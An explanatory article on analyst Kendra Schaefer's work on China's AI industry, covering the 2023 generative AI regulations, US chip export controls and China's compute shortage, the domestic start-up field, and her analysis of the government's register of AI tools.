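# Kendra Schaefer on the State of China's AI Industry

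## Schaefer's work and China's AI boom in 2023

Kendra Schaefer is a partner at Trivium China, a commercial advisory firm, where she leads research on Chinese technology policy. Since 2023, when Chinese companies began racing to build their own versions of ChatGPT, she has followed who makes China's AI models, how these developers manage with scarce chips, and how the government regulates them.

Schaefer worked in design before she moved into policy. According to her U.S. Chamber of Commerce speaker biography, she has been in China since 2002 and started out building interfaces for foreign firms entering the Chinese market. She later advised on how Chinese users behave online, and at Trivium she ran a project on the social credit system, the government's scheme for recording whether companies and citizens follow the rules. According to her profile at the Hinrich Foundation, which works on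 trade policy, she now briefs investors, companies and governments.

Trivium began in 2017 as "more of a social club for China analysts than a business", according to Trivium China's *A new day, a new platform*. Seven years later it had 30 analysts. Kaiser Kuo, who hosts the Sinica Podcast on Chinese affairs, described Trivium's customers as multinational companies and institutional investors when his Sinica Network (2025) took on the firm's podcast. Customers buy daily briefings, and Trivium China's *Trivium Subscriptions* includes one on semiconductors, data policy, big tech regulation and online censorship. They can also pay Trivium China for longer reports or keep an analyst on retainer.

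Trivium's analysts work mostly from text. They read hundreds of Chinese-language laws, policies, articles and think-tank reports every weekday, and they also go to industry events, as Trivium China's *Our process* explains. The firm uses only public information and says it "is not a quant shop", though it adds that it reads the statistics. Schaefer later made more use of numbers, when she began using the government's public register of AI tools. But reading documents and talking to people in the field is a better way to learn what officials want than to learn how good a model is, as she openly acknowledged in 2023.

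### The rush after ChatGPT

OpenAI, an American company, released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The chatbot ran on a large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to understand and produce language. The release came as a shock in China, where many officials had believed the country had caught up with the United States in AI or even passed it. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces that belief to real successes, such as facial recognition, where Chinese firms dominated the world market.

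The month before, in October 2022, the US government had imposed export controls that cut China off from the most advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most AI models. Chinese developers now had a model to copy but an uncertain supply of the computing capacity, or compute, they needed to copy it.

Chinese companies entered the field anyway. By April 2023, the analyst Paul Triolo wrote of more than 20 Chinese companies and organisations in the field, in DigiChina's *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of specialists' comments. People came to call the rush the hundred models boom. Internet giants including Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu joined it, as did older AI specialists such as SenseTime and iFlytek, and research groups at Tsinghua and Fudan universities. Baidu had opened its Ernie Bot to invited users in March.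 A co-founder of the delivery company Meituan raised a large sum for a start-up.

Anyone who wanted to offer such a tool to the Chinese public had to deal with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC had already written two sets of rules on algorithms. The first, in force from March 2022, covered recommendation algorithms and created a registry in which companies file details of how their algorithms work. The second, in force from January 2023, covered "deep synthesis", mainly deepfakes. Schaefer said that Chinese regulators look at what an algorithm does more than at the product it sits in. The recommendation rules therefore covered the software that sets delivery drivers' schedules as well as shopping and video apps. If one driver runs red lights and arrives in 15 minutes, she said, the algorithm sets the same time for the next driver.

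### The draft rules of April 2023

On 11 April 2023, the CAC published a draft of a third set of regulations, on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code. Schaefer discussed it on the Sinica Podcast with Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar at Yale's Paul Tsai China Center who had translated the draft. They recorded the May episode in late April, and The China Project published the transcript as *China’s draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*.

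Kuo, the host, asked how far along the companies were. Schaefer answered that they were in their infancy and that it was almost impossible to tell fact from hype from the outside. Her own team was still on the waiting list for Ernie Bot. She said state media had presented a Fudan University model as China's own ChatGPT, and the researchers then asked everyone to calm down because they were a tiny team and the model was perhaps 70% finished. She also shared what she called a rumour that regulators had warned Alibaba not to release a major ChatGPT clone without talking to them first.

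*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), made the companies' position harder. Its central demand on training data was that providers "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". The data could not infringe intellectual property, and personal information needed the person's consent or another legal basis. Outputs had to be "true and accurate" and reflect the Socialist Core Values, the Communist Party's official list of civic virtues. Providers were responsible for whatever their systems generated, even in products that other companies had built on them.

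Schaefer called the accuracy of the training data "the kicker". OpenAI, in her admittedly crude summary, had fed its machine the internet, which is full of material that is neither accurate nor objective. A Chinese company that obeyed the clause could not do the same. She asked who would decide what counted as authentic. She then asked Daum whether Chinese law defined these terms, and he said of course not.

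Daum's objections were broader. He argued that data can be false in one sense and accurate in another. An old picture of a unicorn shows something that doesn't exist, but a scan of it accurately records the picture. He also thought the copyright clause was circular, because it banned data that infringed copyright when nobody had settled whether training a model on a protected work is infringement. And he wondered whether a developer would need the consent of every passer-by in a street photograph.

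Schaefer largely expected the rules, as written, to stifle innovation. She agreed with Daum that the data standard was unworkable, and said Chinese firms could not legally compete with foreign ones that trained on huge datasets without such a standard. In the short to medium term, she thought the likely result was AI for narrow corporate uses. A carmaker, for instance, owns its customer data, can anonymise it and can show a regulator exactly what the system is for. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University had made a similar forecast in the DigiChina collection. Kuo objected that a giant neural network was excessive for such narrow uses, and Schaefer conceded the point. Daum doubted that AI would stay inside companies, because people wanted it and, he said, China in practice enforces its speech rules when content causes a disturbance.

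But Schaefer kept reminding listeners that this was a draft. She said Chinese regulators "like to fail fast and often", as start-ups do, because a one-party state can issue an unfinished rule and revise it without a long legislative fight. She expected companies to tell the CAC that it would put them out of business, and thought comparing the final text with the draft would show what they had complained about. She did not say how much the CAC would concede.

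Schaefer was less concerned that the labeling requirement was burdensome than that it could not be met. The draft kept the deep synthesis rules on labeling machine-generated content. A chatbot can print a notice under its answer, but the notice is lost as soon as someone copies the text elsewhere. Daum distinguished between a visible label that warns readers and a hidden technical one that lets the authorities trace content to the tool that made it. Schaefer connected the hidden label to an old principle of Chinese internet regulation, that someone should be responsible for everything online. Phone numbers are linked to identity cards, for example, and a connected car carries a chip registered to its owner. She expected regulators to struggle to make machine-generated text traceable in the same way.

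### What changed by July

The CAC and six other agencies issued the final rules on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Readers can easily make the comparison Schaefer had looked forward to by reading the draft alongside AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an archived copy of the English version from Daum's website, China Law Translate.

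| | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public in mainland China; research and internal use exempt |
| Training data | Providers must ensure accuracy and objectivity | Providers must take "effective measures" to increase them |
| Outputs | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
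| Banned content that slips through | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove it, correct the model, report to the authorities; no three-month limit |
| Security assessment and filing | All services to the public | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws are silent | None where other laws are silent; the authorities can still suspend a service |
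| Labels | Required | Required |

The change to the clause Schaefer had singled out was the most useful one for developers, because a company can take measures to improve a dataset scraped from the internet but could never have guaranteed one. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe this as a move from judging results to judging conduct. They think several of the changes came from feedback by companies, including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and by legal experts and state-linked research institutes. Singer and Sheehan also report quiet lobbying, particularly by Baidu. The CAC approved the new text internally on 23 May, thirteen days after the comment period closed, which fits Schaefer's comparison with start-ups well.

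Her forecast of narrow corporate tools did not come true, though she had said it depended on the final version. Eleven companies reportedly had approval to offer generative AI to the public by 4 September, and developers filed 64 services with the CAC in 2023.

The July rules barely changed the draft's controls on speech. They kept the Socialist Core Values requirement and providers' responsibility for content. They dropped the requirement that users give their real identity, but the deep synthesis rules already contained one. Schaefer had said in April that Chinese internet policy nearly always mixes "a little bit of sweet and a little bit of sour". By sour she meant state control of information, and by sweet she meant consumer protection, which she thought foreigners wrongly dismissed as fake. The July rules support her point about state control, but they protected consumers less than the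 draft, which had banned providers from building profiles of users from what they typed. The revision benefited industry. The state gave up a good deal when competitiveness was at stake, including some protections for users, but kept its control over political content.

### Who made the rules

Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives a fuller account of why the CAC gave way. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) describes policymaking as a funnel with four layers. First, an event creates a problem, as ChatGPT did. The Communist Party's ideology and the priorities of its leader, Xi Jinping, define what kind of problem it is. Scholars, journalists and companies then argue about remedies, and finally the ministries write the rules. Ideas move back and forth between the layers, and Sheehan finds little sign that Xi has managed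 AI regulation in detail. The CAC coordinates the process. It drafts a rule with help from experts attached to other ministries, then brings those ministries in as co-signatories.

People outside government have influenced China's AI rules before. In *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) traces the protections for delivery workers in the recommendation rules to a 2020 magazine article that caused a public outcry. The odd term "deep synthesis" came from industry, where the internet company Tencent promoted it because "deepfakes" sounded worse.

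This fits poorly with Schaefer's remark that Chinese regulators can revise a rule without having to argue with somebody every time. Sheehan's evidence suggests that they argue a great deal, though not in a parliament. Schaefer predicted that companies would complain, which suggests that she knew this. The two accounts agree that the state cares most about controlling information. Sheehan ranks this motive ahead of concern about AI's effects on society and the wish to lead the world in AI.

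Singer and Sheehan also attribute the timing to Beijing's tendency to tighten control when it feels technologically strong and loosen it when it feels behind. They argue that it felt behind in 2023, when the economy was weak and youth unemployment stood at 21.3% in June. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, was the second signatory of the final rules, after the CAC. The April draft is a slight problem for this theory, since the CAC wrote it months after ChatGPT appeared. Singer and Sheehan answer that the regulators began by following their old habits.

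### Chips

Schaefer thought people were mixing up two questions about the US export controls. She said the controls would absolutely hold back China's ability to manufacture advanced chips, and that the Chinese industry was already in a bit of a panic. It was much less clear whether a lack of advanced chips would seriously damage Chinese AI, and she told Kuo she had no solid conclusion.

Schaefer described several ways China could delay the effects of the chip controls. Companies that could not buy the restricted chips were renting them through cloud services, which the controls did not then forbid, and the press reported that others were buying them through subsidiaries. The government was also planning a national computing network of eight data-centre hubs, joined by fast fibre-optic lines, with software to send each job to a centre with spare capacity. The crowded data centres near the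 eastern tech cities ran on coal, while those in the west had renewable power and few customers. Schaefer did not expect these measures to work indefinitely. The gap between the chips China could get and the best ones would widen every year, and people in Chinese policy circles were saying that they were in trouble.

The first effects of the controls were milder than that mood suggested. Singer and Sheehan attribute this to chips that Chinese firms had stockpiled and to new ones that Nvidia, the American chipmaker, designed to comply with the controls. Schaefer had mentioned neither, but her refusal to treat the controls as a decisive blow was sound. She also asked how many models China needs to be competitive at home ("Three? Five? 50?"), a question that the hundred models boom made hard to avoid.

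## Many developers and too few chips in 2024

By June 2024, about 50 Chinese companies were developing large language models, the highest of the numbers Schaefer had casually suggested a year earlier. Triolo and Schaefer (2024) gave this count in *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024*, a backgrounder for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank. Paul Triolo then worked at Albright Stonebridge, another advisory firm. He and Schaefer wrote that a handful of very rich companies dominated the field in the United States: Google, Meta and Amazon, plus the start-ups OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection.

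Cloud giants gave the American start-ups money and preferential access to compute. Chinese developers had less of both, and it was divided among more firms. Triolo and Schaefer identify seven start-ups as central to the Chinese field: Zhipu AI, MiniMax, Baichuan AI, Moonshot AI, 01.AI, StepFun and Model Best. Investors valued Zhipu, MiniMax and Baichuan at between $1.5 billion and $2 billion each. Much of the money came from internet giants that were building rival models. Alibaba held stakes in all three of those companies, and in May 2024 it announced an $800 million investment in Moonshot. The same month, the venture arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco put $400 million into Zhipu, the first major foreign stake in a Chinese generative AI company.

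Chinese venture capitalists were warier because their investments in the previous AI wave had gone badly. They had backed four firms known as the "four little dragons", including SenseTime, which struggled to make a profit and was then blacklisted by the US over the alleged use of facial recognition against Uyghurs. This time investors wanted revenue within the year, but generative AI was bringing in little. Baidu attributed 656 million yuan of its cloud unit's sales in the last quarter of 2023, about 8%, to generative AI.

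In May and June 2024, the biggest developers cut their prices sharply. ByteDance's Doubao Pro cost 0.011 cents for a prompt of 1,000 tokens (word fragments), 99.8% less than GPT-4. Most of the cuts applied to running lightweight models. They did not cover fine-tuning or large deployments, so Triolo and Schaefer saw them as a way to win over developers that would have little immediate effect on big corporate customers. They expected the competition to drive some smaller firms out of the market, a subject Schaefer returned to in 2025.

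Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, thought the field was too crowded and argued that China needed only two or three really good models to get businesses to adopt generative AI. Li had a stake in this, since Baidu sold one of the leading models and would have gained from fewer rivals. Triolo and Schaefer noted that the industry had not taken his advice, and they didn't expect one or two models to win, because corporate customers wanted to use several and avoid being locked in to one. But his objection is stronger when applied to chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that a country short of compute can still concentrate enough of it on a few priority projects to train competitive models, but can't support many leading developers at once or serve their models to everyone who wants them.

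### How the chip shortage worked

In 2023 Schaefer declined to say whether US export controls would seriously damage Chinese AI. A year later she and Triolo could describe the controls' effects, which depended heavily on the size of the company.

After the 2022 controls barred Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China, it sold the slower A800 and H800 there. The US government tightened the rules in October 2023. That December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said for the first time that one purpose of the controls was to slow Chinese companies' training of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Nvidia then designed even weaker chips, including the H20. Triolo and Schaefer thought big Chinese buyers were losing interest in these chips because they were so much weaker.

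Companies that had bought chips early were in a strong position. Triolo and Schaefer estimated that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had stockpiled enough advanced GPUs for several years. Start-ups had to rent, often from these same companies, and by one estimate their contract prices had risen by 50% since the previous summer. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said the price of GPU access had changed daily for a long time, and he had to keep changing his strategy in response. Alibaba could invest in start-ups partly by giving them computing credits. Triolo and Schaefer thought the big companies were probably also reserving capacity for their own models and for the start-ups they had invested in. Seventeen city governments offered computing vouchers worth up to about $300,000.

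Huawei was the obvious alternative. Demand for its Ascend chips reportedly exceeded a million units, but it could not make nearly that many. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes them to Huawei's designs, used a 7-nanometre process, well behind the world's best, and was still trying to raise its yield, the share of chips that come out working. US controls on chipmaking equipment made it harder to expand. *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, from the German think tank MERICS, adds that every Chinese chip designer was competing for the same limited 7-nanometre capacity, and that Huawei had access to as much as 70% of SMIC's output.

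A start-up that got Ascend chips still had to make its software run on them. Most developers write their models with open-source toolkits such as PyTorch, which work best with CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips. The specifications of Huawei's Ascend 910B were close to those of Nvidia's A100, but Triolo and Schaefer found that the industry thought Huawei was not remotely competitive in how well its chips and software worked together. MERICS describes frequent crashes, and changes to Huawei's software that could force developers to rework a model for the next Ascend chip.

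Switching was therefore expensive, and the old Nvidia chips kept their value. Huawei did better at selling systems for inference, which means running finished models and is less demanding than training. Zhipu, for instance, bundled eight Ascend chips with one of its smaller models and charged $250,000 a year.

### Testing the forecast

Triolo and Schaefer still expected Chinese developers to have enough compute over the next 12 to 18 months to train most models, "particularly smaller models", using stockpiled Nvidia chips and domestic ones made by Huawei, Biren and Moore Threads. After that, they expected unreliable supply to push Chinese firms to innovate at a different rate from Western ones. They thought Chinese firms could probably stay competitive only by relying on open-source tools, and they worried about whether Meta and others would keep publishing their best open-weight models,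 whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They did not foresee how soon Chinese firms would supply such models themselves.

The forecast ran to the end of 2025, and its main point was correct. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, kept training strong models. But much of the compute came from sources that Triolo and Schaefer had left out or played down.

The backgrounder's largest omission was new Nvidia chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025) report in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China in 2024, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. Most of the Nvidia chips were H20s and H800s, so Chinese companies did buy the weakened chips in large numbers after all. This is the backgrounder's clearest mistake about hardware.

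Smugglers also supplied chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the total through 2025 was between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures chips by the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of all China's compute. The range is very wide, probably because smugglers try to hide their trade.

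Domestic chips did less of the training than Triolo and Schaefer's list implied. Developers trained more than 90% of 130 language models released between 2017 and 2024 on Western hardware, according to Blablová and Rahman. Most of those years came before the forecast, so this figure is weak evidence against it. Blablová and Rahman also found that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia in July 2025, which is better evidence. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. The domestic supply was also partly foreign. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea, according to a teardown cited by Epoch AI.

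### The shortage in 2026

A stockpile of chips also loses value quickly. Epoch AI calculates that the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate it roughly quadruples in 18 months, so a company that relies on stockpiled chips falls behind even if they all still work.

Several of Epoch AI's estimates show how this has affected China. Its estimates of chip ownership come from *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

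| Measure | China | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips made in 2025 | Huawei: about 800,000 | Nvidia: 4.5 million sold |
| AI chips made in 2026 | Huawei: 1.5 million | Nvidia: 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | Huawei: 880,000 | Nvidia: 23 million |
| Share of the world's AI compute owned, end of 2025 | Just over 5% | Five US cloud and internet giants: over 70% |
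| Share of AI compute by where it ended up, since 2022 | About 10% | United States: 72% |

The ownership figure understates the compute available to Chinese companies because it leaves out smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad. Huawei's output is also uncertain. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former US official Chris McGuire cites a US Commerce Department estimate that Huawei could make only 200,000 chips in 2025, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. The dispute makes little difference to the comparison with Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026, more than Epoch AI expects, and still puts its computing power at about 4% of Nvidia's.

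Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, described a similar gap at a Beijing summit in January 2026. He said that US compute might exceed China's by ten to a hundred times. Epoch AI's ownership figures fit the lower end of that range. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Lin added that meeting delivery requirements already used up most of his team's compute, while American labs devoted a huge amount to next-generation research. A count of competitive models would not show this constraint on research.

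The main bottleneck has moved since 2024. Triolo and Schaefer had focused on SMIC and mentioned advanced memory only in passing. By 2026 Epoch AI considered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor, the tightest limit on Huawei. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Maybank analyst as saying that SMIC was also running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

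Chinese developers have coped largely by renting Nvidia chips abroad. Triolo and Schaefer knew about this gap in the US controls, but thought a proposal to make American cloud companies report large training runs would not affect the overwhelming majority of Chinese firms. They reasoned that most firms were building on existing models, and that start-ups training their own would rent from Alibaba or Tencent. That described most firms fairly, but it missed how much the leading developers would come to depend on foreign data centres. By 2026 these supplied about 30% of Chinese companies' AI compute, according to an analyst Kok and colleagues interviewed. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of a July conference in Shanghai, found that training frontier models still relied largely on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies reached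 through partners abroad. Alvin Wang Graylin called the scarcity "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Triolo expected Chinese developers' access to Nvidia hardware outside China to grow.

Four months later the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to stop companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026). Since 19 November 2026, data centres that use advanced US chips have needed a licence to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access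 and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

Tencent promptly warned that a future generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop, and Alibaba warned that it might scale back its data-centre plans. The Maybank analyst expected start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent computing power from their rivals. Triolo and Schaefer had described the same dependence in 2024.

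Beijing is also responsible for some of the shortage. Kok and colleagues report that it has urged companies to buy Chinese chips and withheld approval for about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China, although it holds some US licences. But Huawei had already sold out of its Ascend 910C by August, according to Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China, but Nvidia's H200 supply gap persists* (2026).

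### How far behind the models were

Triolo and Schaefer were more cautious about the models than about the chips. Some close observers believed that the top fifteen Chinese developers had matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, by the end of 2023, and that more of them might match GPT-4 by mid-2024. By some measures, Baidu's Ernie Bot and Zhipu's GLM-4 already had. Triolo and Schaefer warned that matching GPT-4 seemed much harder than matching GPT-3.5, which seemed fairly easy.

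Triolo and Schaefer also distrusted benchmarks, the standard tests that rank models, because developers can game them and a good score may be a poor guide to how useful a model is at work. They called comparing models this way "an art, not a science". The companies' own claims were no more reliable. SenseTime called its new model comparable to GPT-4 Turbo. Robin Li announced that Ernie Bot beat GPT-4 at writing Chinese poetry in the style of the Tang dynasty, which Triolo and Schaefer thought made for headlines but was not a significant breakthrough.

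Joe Tsai, Alibaba's co-founder, said in April 2024 that Chinese AI companies were two years behind their American rivals, and named limited access to advanced chips as one of the main reasons. Benchmark scores suggested a shorter lag. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so Chinese models that matched the first at the end of 2023 and the second in mid-2024 would have been little more than a year behind. But Triolo and Schaefer suspected that the scores might overstate the Chinese models' abilities, in which case Tsai's estimate could still have been right. They reported his estimate, which was an executive's impression, without endorsing it.

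The media entrepreneur Zhao Hejuan was gloomier. She thought OpenAI's next big model could widen the gap from one or two years to ten, and blamed China's weaker research and datasets and its trouble keeping top talent. But in March 2025, before GPT-5 came out, Chinese models held five of the top 20 places on Chatbot Arena, with DeepSeek-R1 in sixth, according to MERICS. That makes a ten-year gap seem unlikely, although the ranking is a poor guide to the hardest tasks. It measures what people prefer, because volunteers compare two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer.

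### A rule on foreign models

Many Chinese developers were building on foreign models, especially Meta's Llama. The government had little control over those models, but banning them would hurt Chinese companies.

In early March 2024 TC260, China's main standards body for information technology, issued security requirements for generative AI. They suggested that companies should build their tools only on models registered with the Chinese authorities. The requirements were not law, but regulators could use them when deciding which tools to allow. Foreign developers were unlikely to register, so strict enforcement would have effectively banned Llama and other foreign models. In late May TC260 published a draft standard to support the CAC's 2023 rules, which omitted the requirement to use registered models.

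Triolo and Schaefer concluded that, for the moment, regulators worried more about holding back innovation than about the security of foreign models. The CAC had made a similar choice in July 2023, when it softened its demands on training data. The evidence is thinner in this case, because Triolo and Schaefer inferred the regulators' motive from a clause missing from a document that was still a draft.

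In practice, the concession let Chinese companies adapt downloaded foreign models, but foreign companies still could not easily offer their own models to the Chinese public. Apple gave up trying to persuade Chinese regulators to approve a non-Chinese model for its devices and began talks with Baidu, Alibaba and Baichuan. Samsung turned to Baidu. Large corporate customers often preferred Chinese models to avoid regulatory trouble. These limits fit the principle Schaefer described in 2023 that someone should be responsible for everything online, since a Chinese developer is much easier to hold to account than Meta.

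Triolo and Schaefer expected the leeway to be short-lived. Officials in Shanghai were already promising support for domestic open-source models, and delegates had raised the issue at China's main annual legislative meeting. But policymakers knew that cutting off foreign models before good Chinese substitutes existed would damage the industry. Meanwhile the CAC kept approving domestic products, clearing more than 40 large language models in six months and licensing 1,432 public-facing AI applications. It had not yet published a formal list of every approved model.

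## What China's register of AI tools showed in 2025

By early 2025 the CAC was publishing its approvals every few months, in batches on two separate lists. Schaefer copied all of them into one spreadsheet, which she released with her findings in Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. DeepSeek had surprised foreign observers early that year with a model that she considered as good as the best Western ones. Investors and policymakers abroad wanted to know whether China had more companies like it, and Schaefer thought the government's records could help answer that question.

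### How a tool gets onto the register

The CAC keeps the register because it wants to control what reaches the Chinese public. The register records the services that companies must file under the rules of 2023. The deep synthesis list is older and much longer, and includes simple image and voice generators as well as large models. The generative AI list began after the July 2023 rules and consists mainly of language models and services built on them. The legal definitions overlap, so a model can be on both lists.

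Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the fullest account of the process. The algorithm filing that leads to the deep synthesis list usually comes first and is largely a formality. If the product is a public chatbot or image generator, the authorities then ask for a much harder filing. The company submits a security self-assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and opens accounts so that provincial regulators can try the model before launch. It may have to retrain the model several times before the CAC is satisfied. The lawyers agreed that the tests were mostly about content, but the CAC doesn't publish them.

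Scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, wrote that many firms only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Sheehan thought regulators were running a licensing regime in practice, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's evidence supports Sheehan on public chatbots. But the CAC has a lighter procedure for applications that call a model someone else has already filed. These register with a local office, which is closer to what Zhang described.

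The CAC publishes only successful filings. Developers can't formally fail, since they can always adjust their models and try again, and some may do so for a long time. Readers of the register therefore can't calculate a rejection rate or identify the models that the process kept from the public.

Companies now file for both generative AI and deep synthesis through a single website. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026) announced that this new portal had replaced the old algorithm-filing system on 9 November 2026.

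### The spreadsheet

Schaefer called every entry a generative algorithmic tool (GAT), "for lack of a better term". A GAT could be a major language model, a phone-line voice generator or a program that makes product pictures for online shops. The CAC's records list each tool's name, owner, province and approval date, usually with a short description. They also show whether the tool is for businesses or consumers and, for consumer tools, which app or website contains it.

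Schaefer added a column for the sector each tool served and another for whether its owner had ties to the state. To find those ties, she ran batches of queries against Chinese state databases and checked a sample of the results. She also linked subsidiaries to well-known parent companies and gave the source document where she could.

Schaefer didn't trust herself to sort thousands of tools by sector consistently, so she had DeepSeek's model do it, limiting it to one category per tool. She reviewed 500 of its choices and judged them fairly accurate but not perfect, though she gave no error rate. The small sector counts are therefore less reliable than the large ones. The true number of agriculture tools could easily be eight or fifteen instead of the eleven counted, while a few dozen mistakes would hardly affect a category of a thousand.

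| What Schaefer counted, April 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Entries on the deep synthesis list | 3,234 |
| Entries on the generative AI list | 505 |
| All entries | 3,739 |
| Companies behind them | About 2,000 |
| Business tools | 1,104, from about 650 companies |
| Entries called "large models" | 971 |
| General-purpose or multimedia tools | 2,053, or 54% by her figure |
| Tools whose owners have state ties | About 834, or 22% |
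| Tools from foreign multinationals | 19, or 0.5% |

The company figures are rough. The spreadsheet listed 2,353 company names, but Schaefer rounded down to 2,000 because large firms register tools through several subsidiaries.

The total probably contains more duplicates than the "few" she mentioned. Baidu's Ernie had two deep synthesis entries, one for its consumer app and one for its business service, according to Bit Wise. Ernie was also among the 346 services on the generative AI list at the end of March, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). If most developers on that list had filed an algorithm first, as the lawyers described, hundreds of models could be in the spreadsheet at least twice.

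The 346 services account for all but 159 of the 505 generative AI entries. Those 159 are probably applications that run on other companies' models. Local offices had registered 105 such applications by the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 233 by June 2025, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025).

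### Finding the serious developers

Schaefer used the split between business and consumer tools to estimate which companies were doing advanced development. A business tool lets other developers connect their own software to it through an API. A consumer tool may just be a face-swapping app that sends pictures to another company's model. She reasoned that a serious AI company would probably sell access to its technology, so companies with at least one business registration were more likely to be doing advanced work. About 650 of the roughly 2,000 companies had one.

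This is more useful for ruling companies out than for identifying likely winners. A firm can sell API access to a model it has only lightly adapted, and 650 is far more than the roughly 50 large language model developers that Triolo and Schaefer counted in June 2024.

The number of entries per company is an even worse guide, because companies with many apps and subsidiaries file more often. Alibaba had the most, with 66, including a model for its logistics arm, a customer-service bot for its shopping site Tmall, a generator of dance videos and a program that writes up the minutes of video calls. NetEase, an internet company that Schaefer didn't think was doing anything revolutionary in AI, had 37. DeepSeek and Moonshot had three each, and MiniMax had five. The register has no column for quality or number of users, so a failed shopping assistant counts the same as DeepSeek's main model.

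### Hundreds of large models

Schaefer thought most of the 971 "large models" were probably lightly fine-tuned copies of a few foundation models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new material, such as a hospital's records, and costs far less than building one from scratch. She was guessing, and the CAC's records don't show which model each tool was built on. She also thought it "highly possible" that another DeepSeek was among the entries.

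Her guess is a good one. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models, 60 of them from academic institutions. Hundreds more teams are unlikely to have trained a large model from scratch in the following year, when chips were so scarce. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) reported an even higher count from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that July. Such totals depend mostly on how people define a large model.

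Local governments also paid companies to file. Zilan Qian reports in *China's AI Landscape*, a ChinaTalk analysis of the same register, that dozens of cities paid between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for each filing. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025. With a reward that large, a company could profit from filing a cheap adaptation that few people would use. Qian suspects that companies filed some entries in response to these incentives, and warns against treating the totals as a measure of innovation.

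Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu accounted for nearly 80% of Schaefer's entries. She attributed this mainly to where the companies had their offices, but Qian points out that richer places can also offer larger subsidies for filings.

Multimedia tools made up 1,114 entries in the register and general-purpose AI 939, while the largest specialised sectors, education and health, had 222 and 203. Schaefer took this to mean that Chinese companies were still competing over core technology and had not yet moved on to applications.

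Her categories make the point look stronger than it is. "Multimedia" included face-swapping and voice-changing apps, and a face-swapping app was her own example of a consumer product that runs on another developer's model. She called 2,053 general-purpose and multimedia entries foundational. Even if these included all 1,104 business tools, the other 949 would not be business tools, and many of those were probably applications already.

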